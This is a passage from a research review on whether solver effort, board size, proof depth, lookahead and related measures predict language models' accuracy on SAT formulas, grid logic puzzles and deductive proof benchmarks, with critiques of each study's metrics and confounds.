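Verma also tested whether models respond to the layout of a formula. The experiment used five pigeonhole formulas, with three to seven holes. Each appeared in its usual form, where the variables are numbered in the order of pigeons and holes, and in 15 versions with the variables renumbered and the clauses, and the entries within each clause, shuffled. These changes affect neither the answer nor the length of the shortest resolution proof.

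Llama 3.3 got all five formulas right in their usual form but only 6.7% of the shuffled versions. Llama 4 got all five originals wrong and 6.7% of the shuffled versions right, so relabelling hardly mattered for it. The natural explanation for Llama 3.3 is that it recognized a textbook example, but a second test only partly supports this. On satisfiable formulas built to look like pigeonhole problems, Llama 3.3 wrongly answered "unsatisfiable" 19% of the time, compared with 2% for random formulas of the same size and density. If appearance alone had determined its answers, the 19% figure should have been far higher. Five formulas is a small sample, but a drop of at least 86 points on every one is hard to dismiss.

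Token counts did not follow solver effort either. Llama 3.3 wrote a median of 555 tokens on expanders and 557 on ladders, and Llama 4 wrote somewhat less on expanders than on ladders. Verma also ran a reasoning model, Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra. With a limit of 16,384 tokens, its median was 8,385 on expanders and 9,998 on ladders, the reverse of their order in solver effort. With a limit of 32,768 and larger formulas, it used more on expanders (19,976 against 17,889), but with only 24 formulas of each kind the difference could be chance. These medians leave out answers that reached the limit, which may well be the hardest cases.

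Nemotron did worst on the random unsatisfiable formulas, which were the easiest unsatisfiable formulas for Glucose. All 28 attempts that produced a verdict used up the 16,384 tokens, and only one verdict (3.6%) was right. Nemotron made no mistakes on satisfiable random formulas. One possible reason is that a single assignment can show that a formula is satisfiable, while ruling out every assignment takes a full search or a proof. A solver can get through ten conflicts in an instant, but a model has to write out each dead end and keep track of them all without an error.

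### Structure at a fixed number of clauses

Jiang and Cai (2026), in *Beyond Clause Count*, also gave models Tseitin formulas and found that families built on different graphs could differ substantially in difficulty even with the same number of clauses. They propose proof length as a way to understand failures on unsatisfiable formulas. Their study is preliminary, and they too found that overall accuracy often hid a strong bias toward one answer. Verma points out that the number of variables, text length and clause length all varied between the families. The type of formula therefore did affect difficulty, but the differences can't be attributed to proof length.

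Es-sebbani, Marquer and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Robustness of Reasoning Models on Parameterized Logical Problems*, studied structure in 2-SAT. A clause such as "a or b" means that if a is false, b must be true, so a formula is a network of if-then links. It is unsatisfiable exactly when, for some variable, being true implies being false and being false implies being true. Es-sebbani and colleagues argue that because a solver handles all such formulas quickly, reasoning models' failures can't be blamed on the amount of search the problem requires.

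Their generators build several families of formulas with the same number of clauses. In one family, a single long loop of links makes each formula unsatisfiable. In another, most variables must equal one of a few free variables or its opposite. A "backbone" family forces some variables to fixed values, and a "bridge" family joins two simple halves with one clause. The table gives results for gpt-oss-120b on 50-clause formulas, with 10 formulas per family and six wordings of each formula.

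| Family | Correct verdict | Valid assignment |
|---|---|---|
| Loop (unsatisfiable) | 57% | none exists |
| Equal or opposite variables | 100% | 8% |
| Backbone | 100% | 98% |
| Bridge | 100% | 83% |

When the model had to supply an assignment that satisfied every clause, it almost always succeeded on one satisfiable family and almost never on another, at the same clause count. The three satisfiable families look equally easy when only the verdicts are scored. Within a family, more clauses usually made the task harder. On the loops, for example, gpt-oss-120b's accuracy fell from 92% with 5 clauses to 40% with 100. Llama 3.3's accuracy rose from 0% to 20%, because with few clauses it wrongly called every one of these formulas satisfiable.

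Some of the structural settings did not affect difficulty as their designers expected. Every loop has two arms, one for each direction of the contradiction. Es-sebbani and colleagues predicted that very unequal arms would be hardest, because one arm is then long. With 75 clauses, equal arms were harder, and at other sizes there was no consistent effect. They now reason that a short arm gives the model less to follow. In the bridge family, accuracy was lowest at intermediate variable density, and some of the larger models recovered at high density, so difficulty is not monotone in that setting.

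One study, *SATQuest* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026), does find that most models become steadily less accurate as solver effort rises. It measured effort by the number of choices a solver made on formulas with 3 to 16 variables. But every formula had four clauses per variable, so those that took more choices also tended to be longer. Length alone could explain the decline, and Verma's matched families were meant to remove that possibility.

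### A test that could reconcile the results

These findings conflict less than they seem to. Jiang and Cai, Es-sebbani and colleagues, and Verma all found that the type of formula affects accuracy even when the number of clauses is similar. Llama 4's 32-point gap is also an effect of structure, though in the opposite direction from what we would expect if difficulty tracked solver effort. We still don't know whether proof length is one of the features that matter. Only Verma came close to isolating it, and the models in that study could barely do the task.

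A better test would need a model that clearly beats guessing on formulas with at least 36 variables, where the solver gap is about tenfold or more. Each unsatisfiable Tseitin formula could be paired with a satisfiable one made by switching the charge of one point. In an expander, this replaces four clauses and leaves the graph, length and density unchanged. As with the matched pairs of Zhang and colleagues, the model would get credit only if it judged both formulas correctly. Testing shuffled versions of every formula would show how much the model's answers depend on layout.

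The model should also have to justify its verdicts. For a satisfiable formula, a valid assignment is enough. For an unsatisfiable one, it could write a proof that a program can check, as Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026) require for other logic problems in *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*. If the model were equally accurate on ladders and expanders, the proofs would also help explain why. Equal accuracy would be strong evidence that solver effort doesn't predict difficulty for models if the model tried values and backed up from dead ends, as R1 did. But if it noticed the even-or-odd rules and added up the charges, equal accuracy would be expected, because the expander is hard only for a method the model didn't use.

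## Grid puzzles: board size, move count and clue structure

Grid logic puzzles resemble satisfiability formulas, since the solver has to find values that satisfy every constraint at once. Generators usually control a puzzle's difficulty through board size. But two boards with the same number of cells can differ greatly in how many arrangements they allow and how much their clues reveal.

### Same number of cells, different puzzles

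A zebra puzzle describes a row of houses whose residents differ in several attributes, and the solver has to work out who lives where. Lin, Le Bras and colleagues (2025), in *ZebraLogic*, give an example with three houses. The residents are Eric, Peter and Arnold, their drinks are milk, water and tea, and their hobbies are photography, cooking and gardening. There are six clues:

- Arnold is not in the first house.
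- Eric drinks milk.
- The photographer is not in the first house.
- The cook lives directly to the left of the milk drinker.
- Arnold drinks water.
- The milk drinker is not in the second house.

The milk drinker has a neighbour to the left, so he can't be in the first house, and the last clue rules out the second. Eric, who drinks milk, is therefore in the third house, and the cook is in the second. Arnold, who drinks water, can't be in the first house, so he is in the second. That leaves Peter in the first house with tea. The photographer isn't in the first house either, so Eric is the photographer and Peter is the gardener.

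With N houses, each attribute has N! possible orders (N × (N − 1) × … × 1). With M attributes, the number of arrangements before any clue applies is

(N!)ᴹ,

or 216 in the example. A board with 12 cells has 64 arrangements if it has two houses and six attributes, 13,824 if it has four houses and three attributes, and 518,400 if it has six houses and two attributes.

Clues also differ in how much they rule out. With five houses, there are 25 ways to place the cook and the milk drinker. "The cook lives directly to the left of the milk drinker" allows 4 of them, "somewhere to the left" allows 10, and "the cook does not drink milk" allows 20. A puzzle made of looser clues usually needs more of them, and the solver may have to combine several before filling in any cell.

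### ZebraLogic: arrangements and solver conflicts

The ZebraLogic generator fills in a board at random, lists the clues that are true of it, and removes clues at random as long as the puzzle still has only one solution. Lin and colleagues used it to make 1,000 puzzles with two to six houses and two to six attributes, 40 at each of the 25 sizes. They grouped the puzzles by number of possible arrangements and counted an answer as correct only if every cell was right.

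| Model | Under 10³ | 10³ to 10⁶ | 10⁶ to 10¹⁰ | 10¹⁰ or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 97.2% | 92.1% | 78.0% | 42.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 98.4% | 95.7% | 73.5% | 28.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84.7% | 28.9% | 4.0% | 1.0% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 81.3% | 22.5% | 1.5% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 39.4% | 0.7% | 0% | 0% |

Accuracy falls from each group to the next until it reaches zero, so the number of arrangements ranks these groups well by difficulty. The comparison between models is less fair, because o1's scores are the best of three runs and the other models had only one run each.

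Puzzles within a group still vary a lot in difficulty. GPT-4o solved 2.5% of the puzzles in the third group. If it had a 2.5% chance on each puzzle, 128 attempts would include at least one correct answer for 96% of them (1 − 0.975¹²⁸). The actual figure was 49%, so some of these puzzles must be far harder for GPT-4o than others, partly because the group covers five board sizes. The calculation is rough, since the 2.5% comes from a single attempt per puzzle in which GPT-4o always chose its most probable next token.

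Lin and colleagues also measured difficulty by running the solver Z3 on each puzzle 32 times and averaging the number of conflicts, or dead ends, it met. If there are none, the solver can usually follow the clues forward without guessing. Accuracy fell steeply as conflicts increased, and most models struggled above 20. The reasoning model o1-preview wrote about 400 hidden reasoning tokens per conflict on puzzles with fewer than 20 conflicts, but its token count levelled off above 30 conflicts.

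Larger boards tend to cause more conflicts, and Lin and colleagues plotted accuracy against conflicts for all sizes together, so their plot does not show that conflicts predict accuracy once size is held fixed. A direct check would split the 40 puzzles at each size into halves with more and fewer conflicts, then compare accuracy between them. With 20 puzzles in each half, the standard error of the difference could be as large as 16 percentage points. Pooling five sizes would reduce it to about 7 points, small enough to detect a large effect.

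In *HardcoreLogic*, Liang, Wan and colleagues (2026) come closer to such a test. They loosened the clues in zebra puzzles, for example replacing "directly to the left" with "somewhere to the left", and classed this as a change to the constraints, separate from an increase in size. Z3 recorded more conflicts on these puzzles, and the accuracy of open models fell by about 34 percentage points. Conflicts may therefore help indicate difficulty for models at a fixed size. But looser clues also leave more possibilities to track in writing, so the extra conflicts may not have caused the drop. Verma's satisfiability formulas, where conflicts varied at nearly constant clause density, showed no such relation.

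### Clue classes in Mystery-Zebra

*Lexical Recall or Logical Reasoning* (Beyer and Reed, 2025) varies board size and clue type separately. Its Mystery-Zebra benchmark includes 4,250 generated puzzles in 42 sizes, with one to seven categories and two to seven items in each. Clues are sorted into 12 levels, with higher levels for clues that reveal less on their own. Level 1 includes "A is B", and level 12 includes "A is not B, or A is not C, or both". A puzzle at a given level has at least one clue from that level, and the generator can take the rest from lower levels.

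Across six open models, accuracy had a strong negative correlation with the number of items per category (−0.70) and a weak one with clue level (−0.17). But Beyer and Reed measured accuracy as the share of cells filled in correctly, and guessing gets half the cells right with two items per category and only a seventh with seven. Guessing alone would produce a correlation of about −0.94 between the number of items and the expected score. Much of the −0.70 could therefore come from the scoring.

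Size still matters after allowing for this. Llama 3.3 70B, the best of the six, filled in 85% of cells correctly on boards with seven categories of two items, but only 33% on boards with two categories of seven. If we rescale these scores so that guessing gets 0 and a perfect solution gets 100, they become 70 and 22. Both boards have 14 cells, but the first has 128 possible arrangements and the second about 25 million. Here the number of arrangements is a much better guide to difficulty than the number of cells.

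The effect of clue level is harder to judge because the levels include different board sizes. Levels 2 and 7 looked unusually hard, and Beyer and Reed suggest that the "between" clues introduced there might be the reason. But "A is between B and C" needs at least three items per category, so these levels leave out the two-item boards, where scores are highest. Llama 3.3 70B scored 43% at both levels, which is also its average over all boards with three or more items, so the mix of sizes is enough to explain the dip. At levels 10 to 12, it scored 31% to 35%, a few points lower than expected from board size alone. This gap may understate the effect of loose clues, since even a level 12 puzzle can consist mostly of easy ones.

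Wording can affect accuracy even when the logic stays the same. GPT-4o was almost perfect on the widely published "Einstein" puzzle, which has five houses and five attributes. When Beyer and Reed replaced all five categories with new ones, its score fell to about the level of guessing. Neither the number of arrangements nor the number of solver conflicts could predict the drop, because the constraints had not changed.

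### Pencil puzzles and the number of moves

In a pencil puzzle, the clues are on the grid, and the solver shades cells, draws lines or writes numbers. Sudoku is the best-known variety. Another is shikaku, where the solver divides the grid into rectangles that each contain one number, equal to the rectangle's area. For example, a grid might have two rows and three columns, with a 4 in the top left corner and a 2 in the top right. A strip of four cells would not fit, so the 4 must be in the 2 × 2 square on the left, and the 2 in the remaining column.

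*Pencil Puzzle Bench* (Waugh, 2026) tested 51 models on 300 grid puzzles, 15 from each of 20 varieties. The 51 include the same model at different reasoning settings. Within each variety, five puzzles needed few moves, five a medium number and five many, where a move is a click or a drag on the board. Nearly every variety had a median area of 100 cells, but the best solve rate by any model was 100% on norinori, 33% on Sudoku and 7% on heyawake. Norinori and heyawake both involve shading cells in a grid divided into regions, so even varieties that look alike can differ greatly in difficulty.

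Waugh then examined how well several features predicted a puzzle's solve rate. The table shows the share of the variance that each accounts for.

| Predictor | Variance in solve rate explained |
|---|---|
| Number of moves | 9.2% |
| Variety | 24.2% |
| Compressibility of the solution | 38.5% |
| Compressibility and grid area | 41.5% |
| Compressibility, area and variety | 62.1% |

Move count is a weak predictor here, although it was used to choose short, medium and long puzzles. Pooling the varieties puts it at a disadvantage because a move means different things in different puzzles, so fifty moves might be a lot for one variety and few for another. A fairer test would compare long and short puzzles within each variety.

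Solve rates also depend on the test conditions. GPT-5.2 solved 0.3% of the puzzles with no reasoning and 27% at its highest reasoning setting. At that setting, 132 of its 300 requests ended without an answer, and Waugh counted these as unsolved. All 132 had run for one to four hours, so some puzzles may count as hard only because they took too long. *Pencil Puzzle Benchmark* (2026), Approximate Labs' announcement of the results, reports that letting GPT-5.2 check its moves against the rules and correct them raised its solve rate on the same puzzles by 35.7 percentage points.

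### What compressibility measures

Waugh calculates compressibility from the solution written as a list of moves, in which a click on column 3, row 5 appears as "mouse,left,3,5". The compression program zlib shortens the list by replacing repeated stretches of text with references to earlier ones and giving common characters shorter codes. The compression ratio is the compressed size divided by the original size, so a list of 1,000 bytes that shrinks to 250 has a ratio of 0.25. A low ratio means that the list is repetitive.

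Waugh suggests that puzzles with repetitive solutions are easier because a model can continue a pattern it has already found. But the paper's explanation assumes that repetitive solutions have high ratios, while under its own definition they would have low ones. The share of variance explained has no sign, so it can't show whether puzzles with repetitive solutions were easier or harder.

Length is another possible explanation. Every move in the list repeats text such as "mouse,left", so longer lists tend to compress better. If, for example, each move takes 18 bytes uncompressed and the compressed list takes 60 bytes plus 3 per move, the ratio is 0.5 for 10 moves and 0.2 for 100, even if the positions are equally unpredictable. The ratio could therefore partly reflect the number of moves, and it could fit better than a straight line because it changes quickly among short puzzles and slowly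 among long ones. Comparing it with the logarithm of the number of moves would help test this.

The ratio also describes the solution, while much of the difficulty lies in finding it. In slitherlink, the solver draws a loop along the edges of cells, and a number in a cell gives how many of its edges belong to the loop. A designer can often remove some of the numbers without allowing a second solution. This leaves the solver fewer clues but doesn't change the loop, the list of moves or the list's compression ratio. The order of the moves is also somewhat arbitrary, because software produced the list from a finished board and a solver could make the same moves in another order.

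Differences between varieties could also affect the ratio, since some puzzles use clicks and others use drags, which have more coordinates. But variety alone could explain at most 24.2% of the variance, and the ratio explains 38.5%. The ratio must therefore also reflect some differences between puzzles of the same variety, though these may be differences in length.

The solve rates are a limited basis for any of these comparisons. Each result comes from a single run, and 49% of the puzzles were not solved by any model, so nearly half the set counts as equally hard. In the single-answer test, four of the 51 models and settings produced 285 of the 603 correct solutions. The analysis therefore depends heavily on which puzzles a few systems could solve in early 2026. Compressibility is promising as a general measure of difficulty, but these results don't establish it as one.

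### New rules on a familiar board

Changing a puzzle's rules can make it harder for models even when the change reduces the work for an automated solver. In HardcoreLogic, Liang and colleagues altered ten kinds of puzzle and compared them with the usual versions. In ordinary Minesweeper, a number gives how many of the surrounding cells contain mines. In one altered version, the numbers refer to clusters of adjacent mines instead. This version gives more clues, and the solver Z3 needed fewer decisions to solve it, but the change lowered the accuracy of open models by about 30 percentage points.

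Liang and colleagues attribute the drop to the need to keep track of which mines belong to the same cluster, which simple pattern matching cannot do. That is plausible, but it also means that the new rule adds work for a model. The number of solver decisions doesn't include the effort of applying the rule to each cell, just as the number of crossings in River Crossing doesn't include the effort of checking who may be together. Unfamiliarity could also contribute, because the cluster version, unlike standard Minesweeper, is not common on the web.

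Changing the presentation lowered accuracy by about 23 points on both Sudoku and the Tower of Hanoi, but by less than 0.1 on Minesweeper. The Sudoku changes included replacing digits with letters, which leaves the logic intact, and using irregular regions instead of square ones, which may change it. People also took much longer to solve the monster-and-globe versions of the Tower of Hanoi.

These figures are estimates from a regression, which assumes that the effects of several changes to one puzzle add up. The open models were also limited to 32,768 reasoning tokens, and unfinished attempts counted as wrong, so some of the drop may come from models that needed more tokens to work with the new rules. However, errors from misunderstanding the puzzle or using an unsuitable method became more common in the altered versions, based on samples of 50 errors per model that other language models classified.

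### Sudoku scores from late 2026

Newer models have improved greatly on some grid puzzles, but less on others. *Lattice Deduction Transformers* (2026) includes tests on Sudoku-Extreme, a collection of very hard ordinary Sudokus, and Snowflake Sudoku, a variant with a different layout. In April 2026, Claude Opus 4.6, DeepSeek V4-Pro and GPT-5.4 failed all 200 puzzles of each kind. By October, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol almost always solved hard Snowflake puzzles, in under a minute and with a few thousand tokens. The April and October scores are not directly comparable, because the October test used 50 puzzles of each kind and a newer version of the Snowflake generator.

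The October models still often failed on Sudoku-Extreme, although it uses the more familiar rules. In many of these failures, the model never produced an answer. Claude Opus 5.5 reached its output limit on 14 of the 50 puzzles, while GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol ended with provider errors on 6 and 11 respectively, after up to 52 minutes. With more time and a higher output limit, the models might therefore solve some of these puzzles.

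## Deductive proofs: planted depth and required depth

Generators of deduction problems use the number of inference steps between the premises and the answer as a difficulty parameter, which seems more direct than board size. But a generator that builds a problem around a five-step proof guarantees only that five steps are enough. The problem may also have a shorter proof, or several proofs with no step in common.

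### How the datasets count steps

A typical problem lists some facts ("Anne is kind") and rules ("If someone is kind, they are patient"), followed by a statement to judge. RuleTaker (2020) and its successor ProofWriter start from random facts and rules. A program works out what follows from them, and the questions come from the results. In ProofWriter, the depth of a provable statement is the depth of its shallowest proof. A fact stated in the text has depth 0, a conclusion one rule away has depth 1, and the standard questions go up to depth 5. RuleTaker counts any statement without a proof as false. ProofWriter has a closed-world version that does the same and an open-world version with a third answer, "Unknown".

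PrOntoQA (2023) generates a random hierarchy of concepts and takes a random walk through it, for example from "Max is a cat" to "Max is a mammal" to "Max is an animal". Each hop is a proof step. The generator has only 17 concept names, and the published problems stop at four or five hops. *Curriculum Learning Teaches LLMs Long-Horizon Implicit Reasoning, Up to a Limit* (Huang, Nickell and colleagues, 2026) had to replace the random hierarchy with a single chain and enlarge the vocabulary to reach 64 hops.

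FLD×2, from 2024, plants its proofs. The generator draws a proof of the requested depth, states its starting assumptions as premises and adds distractors, which are statements the answer does not need. A depth of 5 therefore describes the drawn proof, even if a shallower one exists, whereas ProofWriter's depth is that of the shallowest proof. FLD×2 also uses a wider range of logical rules than ProofWriter and counts applying a general statement to a particular case as a separate step.

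### Five steps and 42 proofs

Suppose the premises are a, a → b, b → c, c → d, d → e and e → f, and the goal is f. Modus ponens is the rule that derives q from p and p → q. Applying it five times derives b, c, d, e and f in turn. If modus ponens is the only rule, this is the only proof.

*Certify What You Plant* (Juran, Kachler and Sileo, 2026) gives an example in which the solver may also merge implications, so that a → b and b → c give a → c. With only the premises a, a → b and b → c, the solver can reach c either by deriving b first or by merging the two implications and applying the result to a. Both proofs take two steps and use all three premises, but they share no step.

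In the full problem, the six premises form a row, and each step combines two neighbours into one statement. A proof is therefore a way of putting brackets around six items in a row. The number of ways to do this with n steps is the Catalan number

(2n)! / (n! × (n + 1)!),

which is 42 for n = 5. All 42 proofs have five steps and need every premise. Yet no step occurs in all of them. The solver can avoid deriving b by merging the first two implications, for example, and can avoid the step from e to f by merging the last two.

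A label of 5 still matches the number of steps in the shortest proof, but no step now appears in every proof, whereas all five did before. The number of levels has also dropped from five to three, because some steps no longer depend on each other. The solver can derive b, b → d and d → f directly from the premises, then d, then f.

### Mandatory steps and the choice of rules

Juran and colleagues define a step as one use of a rule, with particular premises and a particular conclusion. A step is mandatory if it occurs in every proof of the goal. To find the mandatory steps, a program takes any proof, removes each of its steps in turn and checks whether the goal can still be proved. They measure the shortest proof in two ways, by the fewest steps in any proof and by the fewest levels in any proof.

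A problem without mandatory steps may still be hard, since it could have two unrelated proofs of ten steps each. Juran and colleagues therefore distinguish problems whose proofs use the same premises in different orders, like the chain above, from problems where separate sets of premises lead to the same answer.

All these counts depend on the rules the solver may use. Adding a rule can create new proofs but never removes one, so a step that an audit finds avoidable stays avoidable when the solver has more rules, but a step it finds mandatory may become avoidable. When Juran and colleagues added rules that perform two steps at once, the average number of mandatory steps in one set of problems fell from 11.1 to 8.7, although the problems stayed in roughly the same order (rank correlation 0.83).

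Which steps a proof must include depends on the problem and the stated rules. Nobody knows which rules a language model effectively uses, or whether it uses the same ones each time, so these mandatory steps may not make the problem harder for a model.

### What eight datasets require

Juran and colleagues applied these measures to eight existing datasets and could count steps in the four below. ZebraLogic consists of the puzzles about houses and residents, on which accuracy falls as the boards grow. Its step counts here are for single cells. In Blocksworld, the steps are the moves of a plan.

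| Dataset | Stated depth | Steps in the shortest proof | Mandatory steps | Problems with none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofWriter, depth 5 | 5 | 5.05 | 4.74 | 0.7% |
| FLD×2, depth 5 | 5 | 3.08 | 2.08 | 18% |
| ZebraLogic, one cell | – | at most 3.48 | 0.84 | 71% |
| Blocksworld | – | 7.6 | 6.3 | 0% |

ProofWriter's label is accurate, as expected, because it measures the depth of the shallowest proof. Nearly all of the steps the label counts are required.

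In FLD×2, a small part of the gap comes from the extra steps for applying general statements, without which the stated depth would average 4.35, but the rest is real. As the label rises from 1 to 5, the average number of mandatory steps rises only from 0.84 to 2.08. The shortest proof averages 3.17 steps at depth 4 and 3.08 at depth 5, though only 24 problems were at depth 4. The audit also leaves out about a third of the depth-5 problems because their proofs use kinds of reasoning that its rules don't cover, and these problems may well require more steps.

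Solving a ZebraLogic puzzle completely requires all of its clues, but a solver can usually reach a single cell by several routes. A model can therefore get a cell right without working through most of the interactions between clues. This is a good reason to score whole boards, as Lin and colleagues did, rather than the share of correct cells, as Beyer and Reed did.

Juran and colleagues counted premises instead of steps for three datasets. ProverQA comes with a worked chain of reasoning for each problem, but 8% of the easy problems, 30% of the medium ones and 54% of the hard ones can be solved with fewer premises than the chain cites. The chains therefore most often overstate the required premises in the hard problems. LogicGraph problems are designed to have many proofs, and none of the large ones has a premise that every proof needs. In a corrected version of FOLIO, the average problem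 needs 4.1 of its 6.6 premises.

The last dataset, Boxes, describes people putting objects into seven boxes, taking them out and moving them between boxes, and then asks what a box contains. In the standard version, the last sentence that names an object always gives the answer for that object, so the number of operations doesn't affect how much a reader must keep track of. A harder version moves the contents of a box without naming them, and relying on the last mention then gives 82% accuracy after one operation and 54% after five or more.

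### Which measure predicts model errors

The audit involved no language models. To test whether stated or required depth predicts failure, Juran and colleagues gave 763 FLD×2 problems to DeepSeek-V4-Flash and gpt-oss-120b, both at low reasoning effort. Every problem's statement was either provable or refutable, but the models could also answer "neither". DeepSeek was right 90.5% of the time, or 83.5% if replies without an answer count as wrong, and gpt-oss was right 67.0% of the time. Almost all the errors were "neither" answers, so in those cases the models were failing to find a proof rather than finding a wrong one.

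Errors became more common as the stated depth rose, but longer proofs were also more likely to use a general statement. gpt-oss solved 44% of the problems whose original proof used a general statement and 77% of the others. Among problems with the same stated depth, the difference was 20 to 40 percentage points. In a regression, general statements still predicted errors after controlling for all the depth measures, and the depth measures together still improved the prediction after controlling for general statements. However, the depth measures are too closely correlated with each other to determine which of them matters.

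The models have trouble with general statements partly because of wording. FLD×2 often phrases these statements with "some" or "something", and the models read them as claims about one particular thing. Juran and colleagues reworded 161 problems, making changes such as "something" to "everything", without altering the logic. Accuracy rose from 59% to 66% for gpt-oss and from 58% to 63% for DeepSeek. Both gains are at the edge of what chance could produce, so wording probably accounts for some of the errors but not most.

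With stated depth, shortest proof length and general statements held fixed, gpt-oss did better when a larger share of the shortest proof was mandatory. If required steps made a problem hard, it should have done worse. DeepSeek showed no clear effect. Alternative routes to the answer evidently did not help either model find one.

Juran and colleagues then built problems in which every planned step is necessary and the planned proof is the shortest. Ordinary planting rarely produces such problems at large sizes. In propositional logic, only 5% of problems planted with 30 steps needed all 30. Their generator works backward from the goal, avoids patterns known to allow shortcuts, and checks each finished problem.

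In one example, the solver must prove that Kenji is calm. The premises are that Nora is happy or Kenji is calm, that Jonas studies law, that Grace is busy if Tara drinks tea, and that Grace is not busy. The last premise is that if Jonas studies law, then if Tara does not drink tea, Nora is not happy and Bob is tired. The solver has to infer that Tara does not drink tea, derive the inner conditional from the last premise, apply it to get that Nora is not happy and Bob is tired, take the part about Nora on its own, and infer that Kenji is calm. Every proof under the stated rules needs all five steps.

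The table gives accuracy on 407 provable or refutable problems of this kind, with up to 20 mandatory steps.

| Model | 1–3 steps | 4–7 | 8–12 | 13 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b, low effort | 89% | 40% | 13% | 10% |
| gpt-oss-120b, high effort | 90% | 45% | 22% | 13% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 100% | 100% | 99% | 95% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

For gpt-oss, depth predicts failure very well here, and more reasoning effort barely helps. Longer texts don't fully explain this, because the model's accuracy still fell among problems with fewer than 15 premises, from 58% with up to 7 steps to 17% with 13 or more. But the number of premises had about as strong an effect as the number of steps. Gemma made about ten errors, mostly on the deepest problems, and DeepSeek made none.

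In every error that Juran and colleagues traced by hand, the model reported that a premise was missing when it was in the text. Accuracy was 97% to 99% on problems where "neither" was correct, but a model that answers "neither" whenever it fails to find a proof will do well on those problems even if it can prove little.

In these problems, the planned depth, the length of the shortest proof and the number of mandatory steps are equal. The results therefore show that depth can predict failure when the label is accurate and the wording is clear, but not that mandatory steps predict it better than the other two measures. Only FLD×2 allowed that comparison, and the result was inconclusive. Depth alone also does not explain DeepSeek's scores. The model solved every problem with 13 or more mandatory steps but missed about one in ten FLD×2 problems, which require far fewer.

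Changing only the names can affect scores even more. Mystery Blocksworld is Blocksworld with its objects and actions renamed. Juran and colleagues confirmed that the plans have the same lengths and mandatory moves. Language models from before o1 scored up to 62.6% on the original and less than 5% on the renamed version.

### When the usual answer changes with depth

Open-world ProofWriter's depth labels are accurate for provable statements, but a statement whose answer is "Unknown" has no proof to measure, so it takes its depth from the deepest failed attempt to prove it. Few failed attempts go five levels deep, so "Unknown" is the most common answer at depth 0 and is almost absent at depth 5.

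Huang and colleagues calculated that "Unknown" is the right answer to 66% of the depth-0 questions but to only 4% of those at depth 5. As with random satisfiability formulas, giving the same answer every time would look like a collapse in reasoning. A model that finds every proof and refutation but never answers "Unknown" would score about 34% at depth 0 and 96% at depth 5, as if deeper problems were easier.

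Huang and colleagues kept the score for guessing at one third by drawing equal numbers of true, false and unknown statements at every depth. The closed-world version is already split nearly evenly between true and false.

Negation can also reveal the answer. In the ProofWriter problems that Juran and colleagues used to test their trained models, labeling statements with a negation false and all others true gave 94.5% accuracy on the provable and refutable statements.

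The same cue, negation, nearly led them to conclude that training on problems with more mandatory steps helps. They trained a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, on two sets of problems with the same average planted depth, 5.8. The first set averaged 2.5 mandatory steps per problem and the second 5.8. Training on the second set at first seemed to raise accuracy by 11 points on one test. But its refutable statements contained negations more often, so the model could learn to rely on them. Once both sets had the same share of negations, there was no clear difference on any of eight tests.

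### Lookahead and branching

The length of a proof is also a poor measure of how much a solver has to search. Suppose that a leads to b and to c, b leads to d, c leads to e, and the goal is e. A solver starting at a has two options and must look two steps ahead to see that c is the right one. If each statement led to only one other, the first step would be obvious even with the goal a thousand steps away.

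*Reasoning Models Reason Well, Until They Don't* (Rameshkumar, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses this distance as its difficulty parameter. The lookahead is the number of rounds of breadth-first search the solver needs to tell which first step is right, where each round explores all options one step further. It is 2 in the example and 1 in any single chain. The number of branches, B, is the number of options at the start.

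The size of a network can be a poor measure of how much lookahead a problem requires. In NLGraph, an earlier test, the task is to decide whether a path connects two points in a network, and problems are sorted into easy, medium and hard by the number of points. The hard networks have at least 26 points, but they also have so many connections that most paths are short. Rameshkumar and colleagues calculate that the average lookahead is at most about 1.8. DeepSeek-R1 solved 96% of the hard problems and o3-mini solved 99%, even though they had to give the path itself.

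The DeepRD dataset has lookaheads from 2 to 800 and 2, 4, 8 or 16 branches. Each problem comes in two forms. In the network form, the model has to give the whole path. In the proof form, which lists rules about a person with made-up attributes, it only has to give the next step. On networks, accuracy fell abruptly toward zero as lookahead grew, but the drop came at larger lookaheads for the reasoning models than for GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3. On proofs, R1 and o3 began to fail at lookaheads between 10 and 64, which is smaller than on networks. With more branches, accuracy usually dropped at a smaller lookahead. Each combination of settings had only ten problems, so a single score can have a standard error of up to 16 points.

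With two branches, proof accuracy levelled off near 50%, and with four near 25%. A model that picks one of the options at random is right 1/B of the time. If it knows the right step in a share s of the problems and guesses in the rest, its accuracy is

s + (1 − s)/B.

With s = 20%, this gives 60% for two branches, 40% for four and 25% for sixteen. Adding branches therefore lowers the score even if s stays the same. GPT-4o had the highest apparent accuracy on hard proofs because it answered in fewer than ten tokens on average, which Rameshkumar and colleagues attribute to guessing. DeepSeek-V3 wrote long justifications and scored lower.

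Lookahead doesn't fully account for difficulty either. In single chains it is always 1, but the models still failed once the chains became long. When the connections were listed in path order, all the models were nearly perfect, so much of the difficulty lay in finding the next connection in a shuffled list. R1's reasoning is consistent with this. Of 20 network problems where it wrongly reported that no path existed, it had overlooked a necessary connection partway along the path in 15 and one of the branches at the start in 5.

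Training can also change which lookaheads are difficult. Huang and colleagues trained Qwen3-0.6B to give the next proof step without written reasoning. When they raised the lookahead gradually during training, the model reached 98% accuracy on problems with lookaheads up to 256. When they used the full range from the start, it stalled at about 45%, roughly what it would get by choosing between the two branches at random. R1, a much larger model with no special training for the task, struggled at much smaller lookaheads.

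Rameshkumar and colleagues also compare these limits with published mathematical proofs, whose median length is about 16 lines. They treat the number of lines as the counterpart of lookahead. This comparison is loose because length and lookahead can differ greatly, which is why they developed their own measure.

### Depth 22 in Prolog

Each problem in the ProLong benchmark is a program in Prolog, a programming language based on logic, and the model has to decide whether a query follows from it. Al-Negheimish, Ilieva and Kim (2026), in *Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog*, generated 100 programs at each even depth from 0 to 22. Each program has one provable and one unprovable query, so a guess is right half the time. To prove a query, the model has to establish the conditions of its rule, then the conditions of those conditions, and so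 on down to stated facts. Every statement type has only one rule, so the model never has to choose between rules and the lookahead is always 1.

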